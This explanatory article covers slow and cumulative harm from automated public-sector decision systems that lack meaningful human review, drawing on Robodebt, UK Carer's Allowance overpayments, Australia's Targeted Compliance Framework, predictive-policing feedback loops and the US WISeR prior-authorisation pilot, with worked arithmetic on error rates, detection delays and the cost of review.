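# Slow and cumulative harm from automated decisions made without human review

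## What slow harm from automated decisions is

Slow harm from automated decisions is damage that builds up gradually, or is discovered late, when software decides people's benefits, insurance claims, credit or working hours and no person reviews the results. Usually the software repeats a small mistake on schedule and nobody who could spot the pattern is checking, so the harm rarely looks like an accident.

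In an invented example, a tenant on a low wage receives a housing supplement, which an agency's software recalculates on the first of every month. One April the landlord raises the rent and sends the new figure to the agency in a data file. The file fails to load, so the software keeps using the old rent and pays the tenant £9 too little each month. After three years the tenant has lost £324, and no official has opened the case, because no step in the process gives anyone a reason to.

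### The parts of an automated decision system

The agency uses an automated decision system, which is software that makes or effectively settles a decision about a person, using anything from fixed rules to machine learning. Its inputs are the tenant's rent, earnings and household size. A rule calculates the supplement from these, and a threshold stops the supplement altogether once earnings pass a set limit. Each month the tenant gets a notice that shows the amount but not how it was calculated. The only way to get a person to redo the calculation is to send an appeal form within a month of the notice.

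The rule in this case is correct, but one input is out of date. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives out-of-date data as its example of an error in automated decision-making (ADM) that can spread quickly to large numbers of people.

Other systems use a model instead of a rule like the agency's. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a bank might build one for loans. Developers run a machine-learning algorithm on the card transactions of past borrowers, both those who repaid and those who did not. The algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment and produces a model that uses a new applicant's transactions to estimate their probability of repaying. The bank then lends to applicants whose probability is above a cut-off. Nobody wrote the resulting rules by hand, and managers and auditors may be unable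 to read them.

Automated decisions don't have to involve machine learning. The first example of an automated system in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, also includes benefit and tax calculators. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, relied on data-matching and an assumption that people earn evenly through the year.

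Legal definitions can be narrower than this. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) excludes software that merely applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A supplement calculated from a fixed formula might therefore fall outside the UK provisions. Someone looking for harm should still use the wide definition, because the tenant is £9 short whichever definition applies.

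The wide definition also covers software that never issues a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman includes systems that recommend an outcome, summarise a file or gather facts that an official later relies on. If the official sees only the summary, it may determine the outcome.

### How much a person is involved

"A human is involved" can describe very different arrangements.

A fully automated decision takes effect without anyone reviewing it. The ICO gives the example of a factory where a system predicts each worker's productivity and sets their rate of pay for every shift.

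In nominal review, a person signs off on the result without really examining it. The ICO calls this a "rubber stamp" in *Meaningful human involvement*. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if that person signs off on it. Some researchers call human decisions made under that kind of influence "quasi-automation".

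In proper human review, a person examines the case and has the information, time and authority to change the result. Replacing the system's result with a different one is called an override. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The formal power to override is not enough. The EDPS describes Polish employment advisers who, between 2014 and 2019, could in theory override a system that sorted job seekers into categories of support. But they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

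Finally, an organisation may offer review only after a complaint. The ICO describes a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and no one reviews the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. This arrangement is especially weak against slow harm because it relies on the affected person noticing the problem, and the tenant, who had 36 chances to appeal, saw no reason to do so.

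These differences carry legal weight. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO would have the reviewer understand the system, weigh the relevant data and be able to alter the result before it takes effect, and would require this for every decision. Ad hoc spot checks do not satisfy it, since the decisions that nobody picks get no review at all. (The regulator has yet to finalise these tests. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from November, it still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.)

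That is a sensible standard for protecting each person's right to a considered decision, but it is less good at catching the £9 error. A conscientious reviewer with the old rent on the screen would calculate the same amount as the software and approve it every month. Checking a random sample against landlords' own records would be more likely to expose the fault, even though it leaves most cases unread.

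### Slow onset and accumulation

Slow-onset harm becomes visible only long after the decisions that caused it began. Cumulative harm is large in total, but each decision adds only a little, whether to one person over time or across many people. Either kind can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because real cases, like the tenant's, often involve both.

Suppose that a hospital's software wrongly drops one patient from a list for follow-up scans, and a tumour that the scan would have shown causes its first symptoms four years later. The onset is slow, but nothing has accumulated: there was one decision, and it did all the damage. Now suppose that a faulty update on a delivery platform takes 60p from each of 50,000 deliveries on a Saturday. By Sunday the couriers are comparing their pay and £30,000 is missing. That harm is cumulative and there was hardly any delay. (Both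 cases are invented.)

The chatbot Grok caused harm that accumulated quickly, though not through automated decisions. At its peak, it produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rates the harm from a single image as low to medium in severity and the harm from the millions together as severe or catastrophic.

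To find slow-onset harm, an investigator has to keep records and follow people for long enough, whereas finding cumulative harm requires adding up results across cases, which may take an afternoon if the data are there. For example, a three-month pilot would have caught the courier error but not the harm in the scan case.

Some writing on the subject deliberately treats slow and cumulative harm together. Sue Anne Teo's *Artificial intelligence and its slow violence to human rights* borrows the term "slow violence" from work on environmental justice to describe AI harms that are gradual and attritional. Teo is concerned with the erosion of the human rights framework itself, and combining the two works well enough for that purpose, but it is too coarse for planning an audit.

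People also experience harm that accumulates within one life differently from harm that accumulates across a population. If the landlord's failed file covered 4,000 tenants, the agency underpaid them by about £1.3 million over the three years, but no tenant lost more than £324, a claim that a lawyer would hesitate to take on.

### Volume, error rate and delay

The basic arithmetic is short:

wrong decisions = decisions per week × error rate × weeks undetected

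If a system makes 20,000 decisions a week and 1% are wrong, it makes 200 wrong decisions a week. If nobody finds out for 104 weeks, the total is 20,800. The table varies the error rate and the delay but keeps the volume at 20,000 decisions a week. All the figures are illustrative.

| Error rate | Weeks undetected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 20,800 |
| 0.5% | 104 | 10,400 |
| 1% | 52 | 10,400 |
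| 5% | 4 | 4,000 |
| 0.2% | 520 | 20,800 |

Halving the time before a fault is corrected reduces harm as much as halving the error rate. A poor system that someone checks every month does less damage than a fairly good one that nobody checks for two years. An auditor can therefore learn little about the scale of harm from an accuracy figure alone.

Watching the delay matters even more when a wrong decision stays in force. If an agency wrongly refuses 200 people a benefit each week for 104 weeks before it finds the fault and corrects every case, the first people refused wait 104 weeks and the last wait hardly at all, so the average wait is about 52 weeks. The total is 20,800 × 52, or roughly 1.08 million person-weeks without the benefit. Halving the error rate would halve this total, but halving the delay would cut it to a quarter, because half as many people would be refused and each would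 wait half as long on average.

Profiling is predictive, as the ICO notes, so it always leaves some margin of error, but an organisation can usually choose to look for errors sooner. Automation tends to make errors take longer to find. Caetano and colleagues observe that front-line staff often hear at once from the people a bad decision affects, and that an automated system may be worse at receiving such feedback. An agency could replace its clerks with more accurate software and still make more wrong decisions, if the clerks' mistakes used to surface in weeks and the software's take years.

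The formula counts decisions rather than people, so 20,800 wrong decisions could mean 20,800 people wronged once or the same 200 people wronged every week for two years, and the second group may be in far worse trouble. It also assumes a steady error rate, which changes in the data or the rules can upset. Strictly, the last term should run until someone corrects the fault, not just until someone discovers it. The formula also treats errors as separate. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) object to this last assumption in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because the order of events matters and because an institution that keeps relying on similar recommendations may entrench a bias across many cases.

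### Why the harm stays out of sight

This kind of harm is hard to find because no single event marks it, each affected person sees only their own case, and several causes act together.

Li and colleagues give the fullest recent account of why this makes accumulating harm less visible. Their position paper is mostly about chatbots, but it also covers recurring decisions by institutions. They begin with what they call salience and observability. A catastrophe happens at a recognisable moment, so it is easy to describe and hard to ignore. A reviewer can copy and inspect even a lesser failure, such as a chatbot's dangerous answer. A gradual change may leave nothing comparable to inspect, because each reply can look fine to an outsider while contributing to a pattern the outsider cannot see. They add that it is hard to attribute an outcome to the system when people and organisations also influence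 it so much, and hard to measure a change without first choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline.

They draw from this the idea of "trajectory neglect", in which assessors who concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. They warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because every output in a sample was acceptable. An auditor of the housing supplement would make this mistake by reading fifty payment letters, finding each within £10 of the right amount and closing the file.

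The argument shows how such harm could go unseen, but not that it exists, and Li and colleagues say that repeated use of AI is not harmful in itself. The same caution applies to the hypothesis, from the literature they build on, that gradual harms could add up to an existential risk. The argument also applies slightly less well to automated decisions than to chatbots. A shift in someone's confidence leaves no trace, but a benefit payment leaves a record of the amount, which anyone with the right rent figure can recompute. If the pattern stays hidden at the agency, that is largely because nobody has compared the records.

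Existing systems for reporting AI failures do little to help with slow harm, because most look for events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two public databases that define an incident as a single event, which one of them requires to be "sudden". The paper acknowledges that accumulating harms are unlikely to appear in these databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, reports the same bias towards acute and legally visible harm. Gomez and colleagues find it in legislation too. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together, whereas the EU's rules for financial firms require them to group computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for ongoing, low-severity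 harms across large populations, with no clear start and no single incident to isolate, a description that fits the underpaid tenants well.

Each tenant sees only one letter. The amount looks plausible, and comparing it with a neighbour's would not help, because the neighbour has a different rent and wage. Even a tenant who spots the shortfall will probably take it for a one-off. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No one can afford to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Such a case leaves no trace in incident databases, so an empty record is weak evidence that a system is harmless.

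Slow harm is also hard to trace to a single cause. Suppose the tenant falls into arrears in the third year. The missing £9 a month contributed, but so did a cut in hours and a winter fuel bill, and the arrears might have happened without it. Gomez and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their reporting criteria on psychological harm from chatbots. They could not tell from a single interaction whether the harm would have occurred without the AI, and they could assess its severity only after grouping the interactions. Likewise, the tenant's file cannot show whether the arrears would have happened without the missing £9. Comparing the 4,000 tenants in the failed data file with similar tenants whose rents loaded correctly might show how many extra people fell into arrears, but not whether this tenant was one of them.

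## How small errors build up into large harm

The landlord's failed data file cost 4,000 tenants about £1.3 million because the software repeated one mistake every month for three years. Small errors can also grow in less obvious ways. Staff may leave warnings unopened, software may keep applying a rule after a parliament has changed it, or a system's decisions may distort the records it uses to make later decisions. An investigator has to work out which of these has happened, because the evidence for each is in a different place.

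### One wrong assumption applied to everyone

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Australian government used software to reclaim payments from people who, it believed, had earned more than they reported, and it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. (Amounts in the Australian cases are in Australian dollars.)

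The error came from a mismatch between two sets of records. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a total for the year, according to the Law Society Journal. The software spread that total evenly over the year, a step called income averaging. It then compared the average with the earnings people had reported while on benefit and based the debt on the difference, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

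An invented case shows the effect. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. Suppose that the rules let people earn $150 a fortnight before they lose any benefit (the "free area") and then take away 50 cents for each further dollar (the "taper"). The software calculates:

averaged earnings = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

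supposed overpayment = ($1,000 − $150) × 50% = $425 a fortnight

supposed debt = $425 × 13 = $5,525

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, and the same steps would give the right answer for someone who really did earn $1,000 every fortnight. But the assumption of steady earnings fails for people whose earnings vary, which is very often true of those who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about the flaw in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

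Before Robodebt, an official investigated each case in which the records suggested an overpayment. *The Harm That Data Do*, Joanna Redden's article in Scientific American, reports that after the department removed that step, it went from sending 20,000 debt notices a year to sending up to 20,000 a week. Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money, which could mean spending hours on the phone and searching for payslips up to seven years old. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the public inquiry into the scheme called this plainly unreasonable because people had no reason to expect such a demand when they declared their income.

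Reversing the burden of proof also hid the error, because when a recipient didn't reply, the agency could not tell whether they accepted the debt or had lost their payslips.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, yet it ran for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging when individuals appealed. But each successful appeal dealt with only one person's debt, and the formula continued to produce others.

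The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One would have the tribunal publish first-instance decisions that reach significant conclusions about the law, which might have made the pattern of lost appeals visible much sooner. Others would give people a clear route to review of an automated decision, open the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and have a public body audit such systems. The commission found that averaging, as the department used it, did not even produce accurate results. Albanese, as prime minister, quoted a description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, deaths that are not reflected in any total of money wrongly claimed.

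The government refunded or cancelled the debts, but compensation has taken much longer. The first class action settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022. SBS News reports that the Royal Commission then uncovered information the settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is an average of $3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

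### Warnings that nobody opens

An agency can also hold evidence of an error in its own computers for years. Carer's Allowance is a UK benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole week's allowance. A hypothetical carer who earned £1 too much every week for a year would gain £52 in wages and owe £4,331.60.

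Since autumn 2018, automatic alerts based on the tax authority's payroll data have told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) when a carer's pay seems to exceed the limit. In principle, DWP could tell the carer about the problem within weeks. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) explains why many carers did not hear for years.

The software first discarded alerts that could not matter, such as those for people with no live claim. It queued the rest by how likely each was to change a carer's award, based only on the type of alert and how often the person was paid. It ignored how far their pay was over the limit. Staff worked down from the top of the queue. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24 they processed about half of the alerts, because the department had funded the work to meet a savings target and half was enough to meet it.

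The software deleted an alert after 187 days in the queue unless a new one arrived for the same carer, which restarted the count. A carer who was over the limit month after month could therefore stay in the queue indefinitely. Sayce heard of one alert that had been there for more than five years. When a caseworker finally opened an alert, they checked the carer's earnings as far back as the data went, which could be six years, and the debt covered all the overpayments they found.

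In practice, the ranking of alerts and the staffing level determined which carers' debts were left to grow, and no official made that decision for any particular carer. An audit of automated decisions should therefore include a queue like this, even though a person makes the final decision on every alert that gets opened.

Of the 50,000 cases that staff investigated in 2022–23, 12,600 led them to detect or prevent an overpayment. If the half of the alerts that staff did not open was similar, the department missed about 12,000 more that year, though later alerts would have revealed some of them. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, found that outstanding Carer's Allowance debt rose from £150.2 million in 2018–19 to £251.7 million in 2023–24.

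The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which Sayce takes as a sign that staff were finding overpayments earlier. But 339 of the overpayments the department identified in 2023–24 were above £10,000, and an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed them.

Sayce also had an unusual chance to check whether the ranking worked, because staff processed 76% of alerts in 2024–25. If the software had been putting the most productive alerts first, the extra alerts should have turned up fewer overpayments and lowered the success rate. The rate stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the ranking did little, although the mix of alerts might also have changed that year. An auditor can run a similar check on any system that decides which cases staff see by having staff review a random sample of the lowest-ranked cases.

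In a trial in summer 2024, the department texted more than 3,500 carers to warn them when an alert arrived. Nearly 2,000 responded, and the department identified about 2,500 overpayments. It judged the trial inefficient and heavy on staff time, but has continued to test text alerts.

Prompt warnings would have kept the debts small, but they would not have shown that some carers owed nothing. The regulations allow DWP to average a carer's irregular earnings, so that carers need not lose the allowance because of one busy week. The department's internal guidance was so restrictive that, staff told Sayce, they almost never averaged earnings. Sayce concluded that the guidance did not match the regulations. Robodebt made the opposite error by averaging earnings when the law did not permit it.

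The faulty guidance was in use from April 2015 to September 2025, according to Timms (2026) in *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments*. The department began to reassess past cases on 13 April 2026. It expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, with £75 million of funding over three years. It may already have deleted the records for older cases, as data protection rules require, so the carers who have waited longest will have to come forward through an online form that it aims to open in late 2026.

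Meanwhile the department is still collecting the debts. Richmond Carers Centre's *Carer's Allowance Reassessment* (2026) reports that the department decided not to pause recovery during the exercise. Carers were still waiting in October, when a written parliamentary exchange, *Carer's Allowance* (Milne and Timms, 2026), discussed what the department was telling them. The minister answered that most did not need to do anything. The National Audit Office is examining the department's progress and plans to report in winter 2026/27.

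### The law changes and the software does not

Software can keep applying a rule perfectly after the rule is no longer the law. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises job seekers who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. Job seekers earn demerits for these failures. After five demerits and two assessments of whether the tasks are within their abilities, they can enter a "Penalty Zone", where their benefit is cancelled on the third failure. They must then wait four weeks and apply again.

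Until April 2022, an official who found that the job seeker had no reasonable excuse for that third failure had to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the relevant section, so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. Someone who missed a morning appointment and turned up the same afternoon, for example, might not deserve to lose a month's income. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and nobody considered whether cancellation was right. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful.

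The 985 cases between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 affected 964 people. That is about eight cases a week across the country, too few to noticeably change national statistics.

The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element from Robodebt a key factor in the harm. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, an official did look at each case, but this made no difference because the official had authority to rule on the excuse but not on the cancellation. An auditor who asked whether a person was involved would have received a truthful "yes". A better audit would have listed every question that the law requires someone to answer, and then asked who or what answers each one.

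The Ombudsman described how two agencies missed the effect of a one-word amendment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, believed the amendment brought the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later, and an email afterwards recorded that the change would not affect Services Australia.

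Staff tested whether the software followed the department's business rules and whether policy and legislation supported its decisions, but these checks did not help because everyone took it for granted that automatic cancellation was lawful. The Ombudsman advises agencies to begin such tests with the legislation itself and to repeat them whenever someone modifies the system. Nobody modified the system in this case, so agencies also need to repeat the tests whenever the law is amended.

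Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. About a third of the period of unlawful cancellations came after that warning. The Ombudsman accepts that the position may have been unclear at first, but concludes that the department was certain enough to act by March and that, by waiting, it left job seekers to bear the risk.

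The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46% of the job seekers affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. The error therefore affected them disproportionately, but this does not show that the software treated them differently from others in the Penalty Zone, because they may already have been overrepresented there.

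By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman found the process neither fair nor reasonable because people seeking more had to find old information to support their claims, even though the agency had made the mistake. Robodebt's recipients had faced much the same demand. The number of people affected may grow. The second report raises concerns about cancellations under another section of the Act, and cites an analysis in the Guardian that put the number of people whose cancellations were illegal at more than 300,000.

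The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare* (2026) reports that the government has since set aside $44 million to repair the system, much of it for human decision-makers. These decision-makers will need the authority to decide the question that the software skipped.

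### Decisions that shape their own data

In the cases so far, the error stayed the same size but did more damage the longer it continued. An error can also grow through feedback, when each decision changes the data used to make the next one.

Predictive policing is the standard example. Software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, the patrols find crime where they go, and those crimes are added to the records the software uses next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves with a mathematical model that this can send police back to the same neighbourhoods again and again, regardless of the true crime rate.

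The model is easiest to follow as a game with an urn and two districts, North and South:

1. Put one red ball in the urn for North and one blue ball for South.
2. Each morning, draw a ball at random, send the day's patrol to that district and put the ball back.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. If it finds nothing, leave the urn alone.
4. Repeat the next day with whatever is now in the urn.

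Suppose the two districts have exactly the same amount of crime. On the first day the patrol happens to go north and finds crime, so the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of going north the next day is two in three. If the patrol goes north again and finds more, the chance rises to three in four, while crime in the south goes undetected because the patrol isn't there.

The proportions eventually settle, but at a level that depends on early luck. From this starting point every split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of two identical districts will end up with more than three quarters of the patrols. Someone who later inspected the records would see far more crime in that district and might well conclude that the software had been right.

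A real difference in crime makes the result more lopsided. Suppose a patrol finds crime on 60% of its visits to North and 50% of its visits to South. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 55% of them to North. In the urn model, North's share instead rises slowly towards 100%, because North gets more visits as its balls accumulate, and each visit there is also slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to South.

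Ensign and Friedler show that changing the software's inputs can stop the runaway loop without changing the software itself. In the urn, one way is to draw a second ball after every find and add a new ball only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If most of the balls are red, a find in North will usually add nothing, while a find in South will usually add a ball. This exactly offsets the extra visits to North, and the urn settles at 55%.

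Police also learn about crime from residents' reports, including in places they don't patrol. Ensign and Friedler find that these reports can weaken the loop but cannot remove it without a correction of this kind. The reports may also be skewed if people in some districts are less willing to call the police.

The urn model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that patrols deter crime. If they do, patrols will find less crime in the district they visit most, and the loop will be weaker. The model also never removes a ball, so old records always count. A system that discards old records would be less affected by early chance results, but it could end up with no records from a district that is rarely patrolled. The proof shows that a runaway loop can develop even when the records are honest and the arithmetic is correct. Measuring how strong the loop is in a given city requires data from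 places where the software did not send anyone.

The same problem arises wherever an organisation learns the truth only about the people it selects. A benefits agency that investigates only flagged claims can find fraud only among those claims. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its wrongful refusals do not appear as errors in its data. A model trained on that data may then refuse similar people with more confidence. DWP did not learn that its ranking of alerts was poor until staff began opening alerts they would previously have left.

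### The same people every month

Two systems with identical error rates can do very different damage, depending on whether the errors move around. Suppose that an agency pays 10,000 people every month and gets 2% of the payments wrong. If the errors are independent, meaning that one month's mistakes have no bearing on who suffers the next month's, the chance that a given person has at least one wrong payment in two years is:

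1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

If the error is systematic, something about a person's case causes it, such as an unusual pay cycle that the software misreads. The same 2% then get the wrong amount every month and the other 98% never do. The table compares the two kinds of error over 24 months, assuming each error costs the recipient £50. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Independent errors | Systematic error |
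|---|---|---|
| Payments wrong each month | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong payments in total | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| People affected at least once | about 3,840 | 200 |
| People affected four or more times | about 12 | 200 |
| Average loss per person affected | about £62 | £1,200 |

A manager who watches the monthly error rate sees no difference between the columns. Complaints may make the systematic error look less serious: if one affected person in ten complains, the independent errors produce 384 complaints and the systematic one produces 20. People affected by the systematic error are also less likely to notice it. Someone whose payment drops by £50 in March can compare it with February's, but someone whose payment has always been £50 short has no correct month to compare it with.

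Most people can get through one month in which they are £50 short by borrowing a little or putting off a bill. If the same person is £50 short for 24 months in a row, their savings run out and their debts start to attract charges. The total loss of £1,200 can therefore do much more harm to one person than a single loss of £50 does to each of 24 people.

Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the arithmetic, but independent errors are uncommon in software. A wrong rent or a misread contract usually stays on file until someone replaces it. The 38% figure therefore probably overstates how many people a real system harms and understates how badly it harms them. Errors also tend to cluster among people who share a circumstance, such as those with irregular earnings in Robodebt or the families whom officials wrongly treated as fraudsters in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

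Carer's Allowance shows how an average can hide such a group. DWP judged the scale of the problem mainly by comparing the number of overpayments with the total number of claimants, but most claimants have no job and cannot breach an earnings limit. Sayce looked only at claimants who did paid work and found that DWP had detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five of them between 2019 and 2024, a figure nobody had worked out before. That was more than five times the estimated overpayment rate for the benefit as a whole. For many carers, the same error recurred week after week. In 2023–24, more than 1,000 people learned that they owed between £5,001 and £10,000, roughly 14 to 30 months of the allowance.

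An auditor can tell the two patterns apart by rechecking in September the people whose cases were wrong in March, provided nobody has corrected the errors in the meantime. In the invented agency, about 2% of these cases will be wrong again if the errors are independent, and all of them will be if the error is systematic.

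## Why human checks are removed, and how to test one that remains

Robodebt grew to as many as 20,000 notices a week after a department removed the official who used to investigate each case. Even a careful and well-meaning organisation may remove a check like that, because a check can be well worth having and still lose money for whoever pays for it.

### What review costs and who gains from it

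Suppose that an agency spends $15 a case on human review. Its software gets 1% of decisions wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those, and an error that gets through costs the person affected $5,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Then:

harm prevented per case = 1% × 60% × $5,000 = $30

The agency spends $15 to prevent $30 of harm, which is a good use of money. But the harm falls on other people, and it reaches the agency only if someone wins a refund or compensation. If only 1% of errors ever come back as a cost:

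saving to the agency per case = $30 × 1% = 30 cents

At a million cases a year, dropping review saves the agency $15 million but adds $300,000 in refunds. The people it serves lose $30 million, which isn't counted in any budget.

Review would pay for itself only if the agency bore half of the harm. Reviewing only the riskiest cases prevents far more harm per review but still saves the agency little. Suppose the riskiest tenth of cases contains half of the errors, so that 5% of those cases are decided wrongly. Reviewing one of them prevents $150 of harm on average, ten times what the review costs, but saves the agency $1.50.

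Review can also cost more than the harm it prevents. If each error cost the person $1,000 instead of $5,000, review would prevent $6 of harm for $15, and the agency would be right to spend the money on something else. An auditor should therefore do this calculation with real figures before objecting to the removal of a check.

An agency's incentive to review decisions also depends on the direction of the error. When software pays someone $5,000 too much, the agency bears the whole loss, so review saves it $30 a case. It can therefore serve its own interests by checking generous decisions closely and leaving harsh ones unreviewed. Asking which decisions are reviewed is a quick way to find out whom the checks protect.

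An agency can comply cheaply with a law that requires a person to approve each decision. A reviewer who is paid $45 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each case costs 25 cents a case, which is $14.75 less than a proper review. That reviewer might catch only one error in a hundred, but the agency can still truthfully say that a person approves every decision.

The model leaves out conscience, reputation and politics, which sometimes keep a check in place. It also leaves out timing. Robodebt did eventually cost the government money, but the second settlement came eleven years after the scheme began, and a manager with an annual budget gets the saving from removing a check within the year.

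### Savings targets and queues

Governments often count savings before anyone knows whether the decisions that produce them are right. Once a treasury has counted a saving, a reviewer who restores someone's support adds to an overspend. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions opened only half of its Carer's Allowance alerts because that was enough to meet a savings target. Australia may be creating a similar pressure in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The May 2026 budget forecast $37.8 billion in NDIS savings over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). The scheme is also moving towards computer-guided tools that generate people's budgets, as Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes. The forecast covers the reforms as a whole, and there is no evidence yet that it has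 influenced the tools.

Long queues are another, more sympathetic reason to remove human checks. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the ANAO, Australia's national auditor. Spending an extra 20 minutes on each assessment would take about 37,700 hours of staff time. Each careful review makes other people wait longer, and it is easier to count the people waiting than those who were wrongly assessed because staff hurried.

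### Paying contractors from averted spending

A six-year US pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) creates a more direct incentive. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally required doctors to seek prior authorisation, or permission in advance, for only a short list of procedures. Under the pilot, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lengthened the list on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS argues that paying for each service separately encourages unnecessary treatment, and that private insurers have reduced such treatment with AI and prior authorisation.

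CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the process. A doctor sends a request to the private contractor for the state, whose software and clinicians compare it with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor can treat the patient without sending a request, but Medicare then holds the claim until the contractor has reviewed the medical records.

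CMS pays the contractor for requests it refuses, using this formula:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the contractor can't take credit for those. The quality multiplier ranges from 90% to 100%. For a hypothetical procedure with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, a contractor earns nothing for an approval, but for a refusal it earns $900 if it has top quality scores and $810 if it has the worst.

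CMS added several safeguards. A clinician must review a request and confirm that it fails the coverage rules before the contractor can refuse it on those grounds. The doctor can resubmit as often as they like and can ask to speak to a reviewer with relevant expertise. If a resubmission succeeds within 120 days of the first decision, or the claim succeeds on appeal, CMS withholds the contractor's fee or takes it back. Doctors who make at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved become exempt for at least a year. Contractors may set a lower approval threshold, and Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) puts it at 80%. Exempting reliable doctors is sensible because it reserves review for cases where it is more likely to find a problem.

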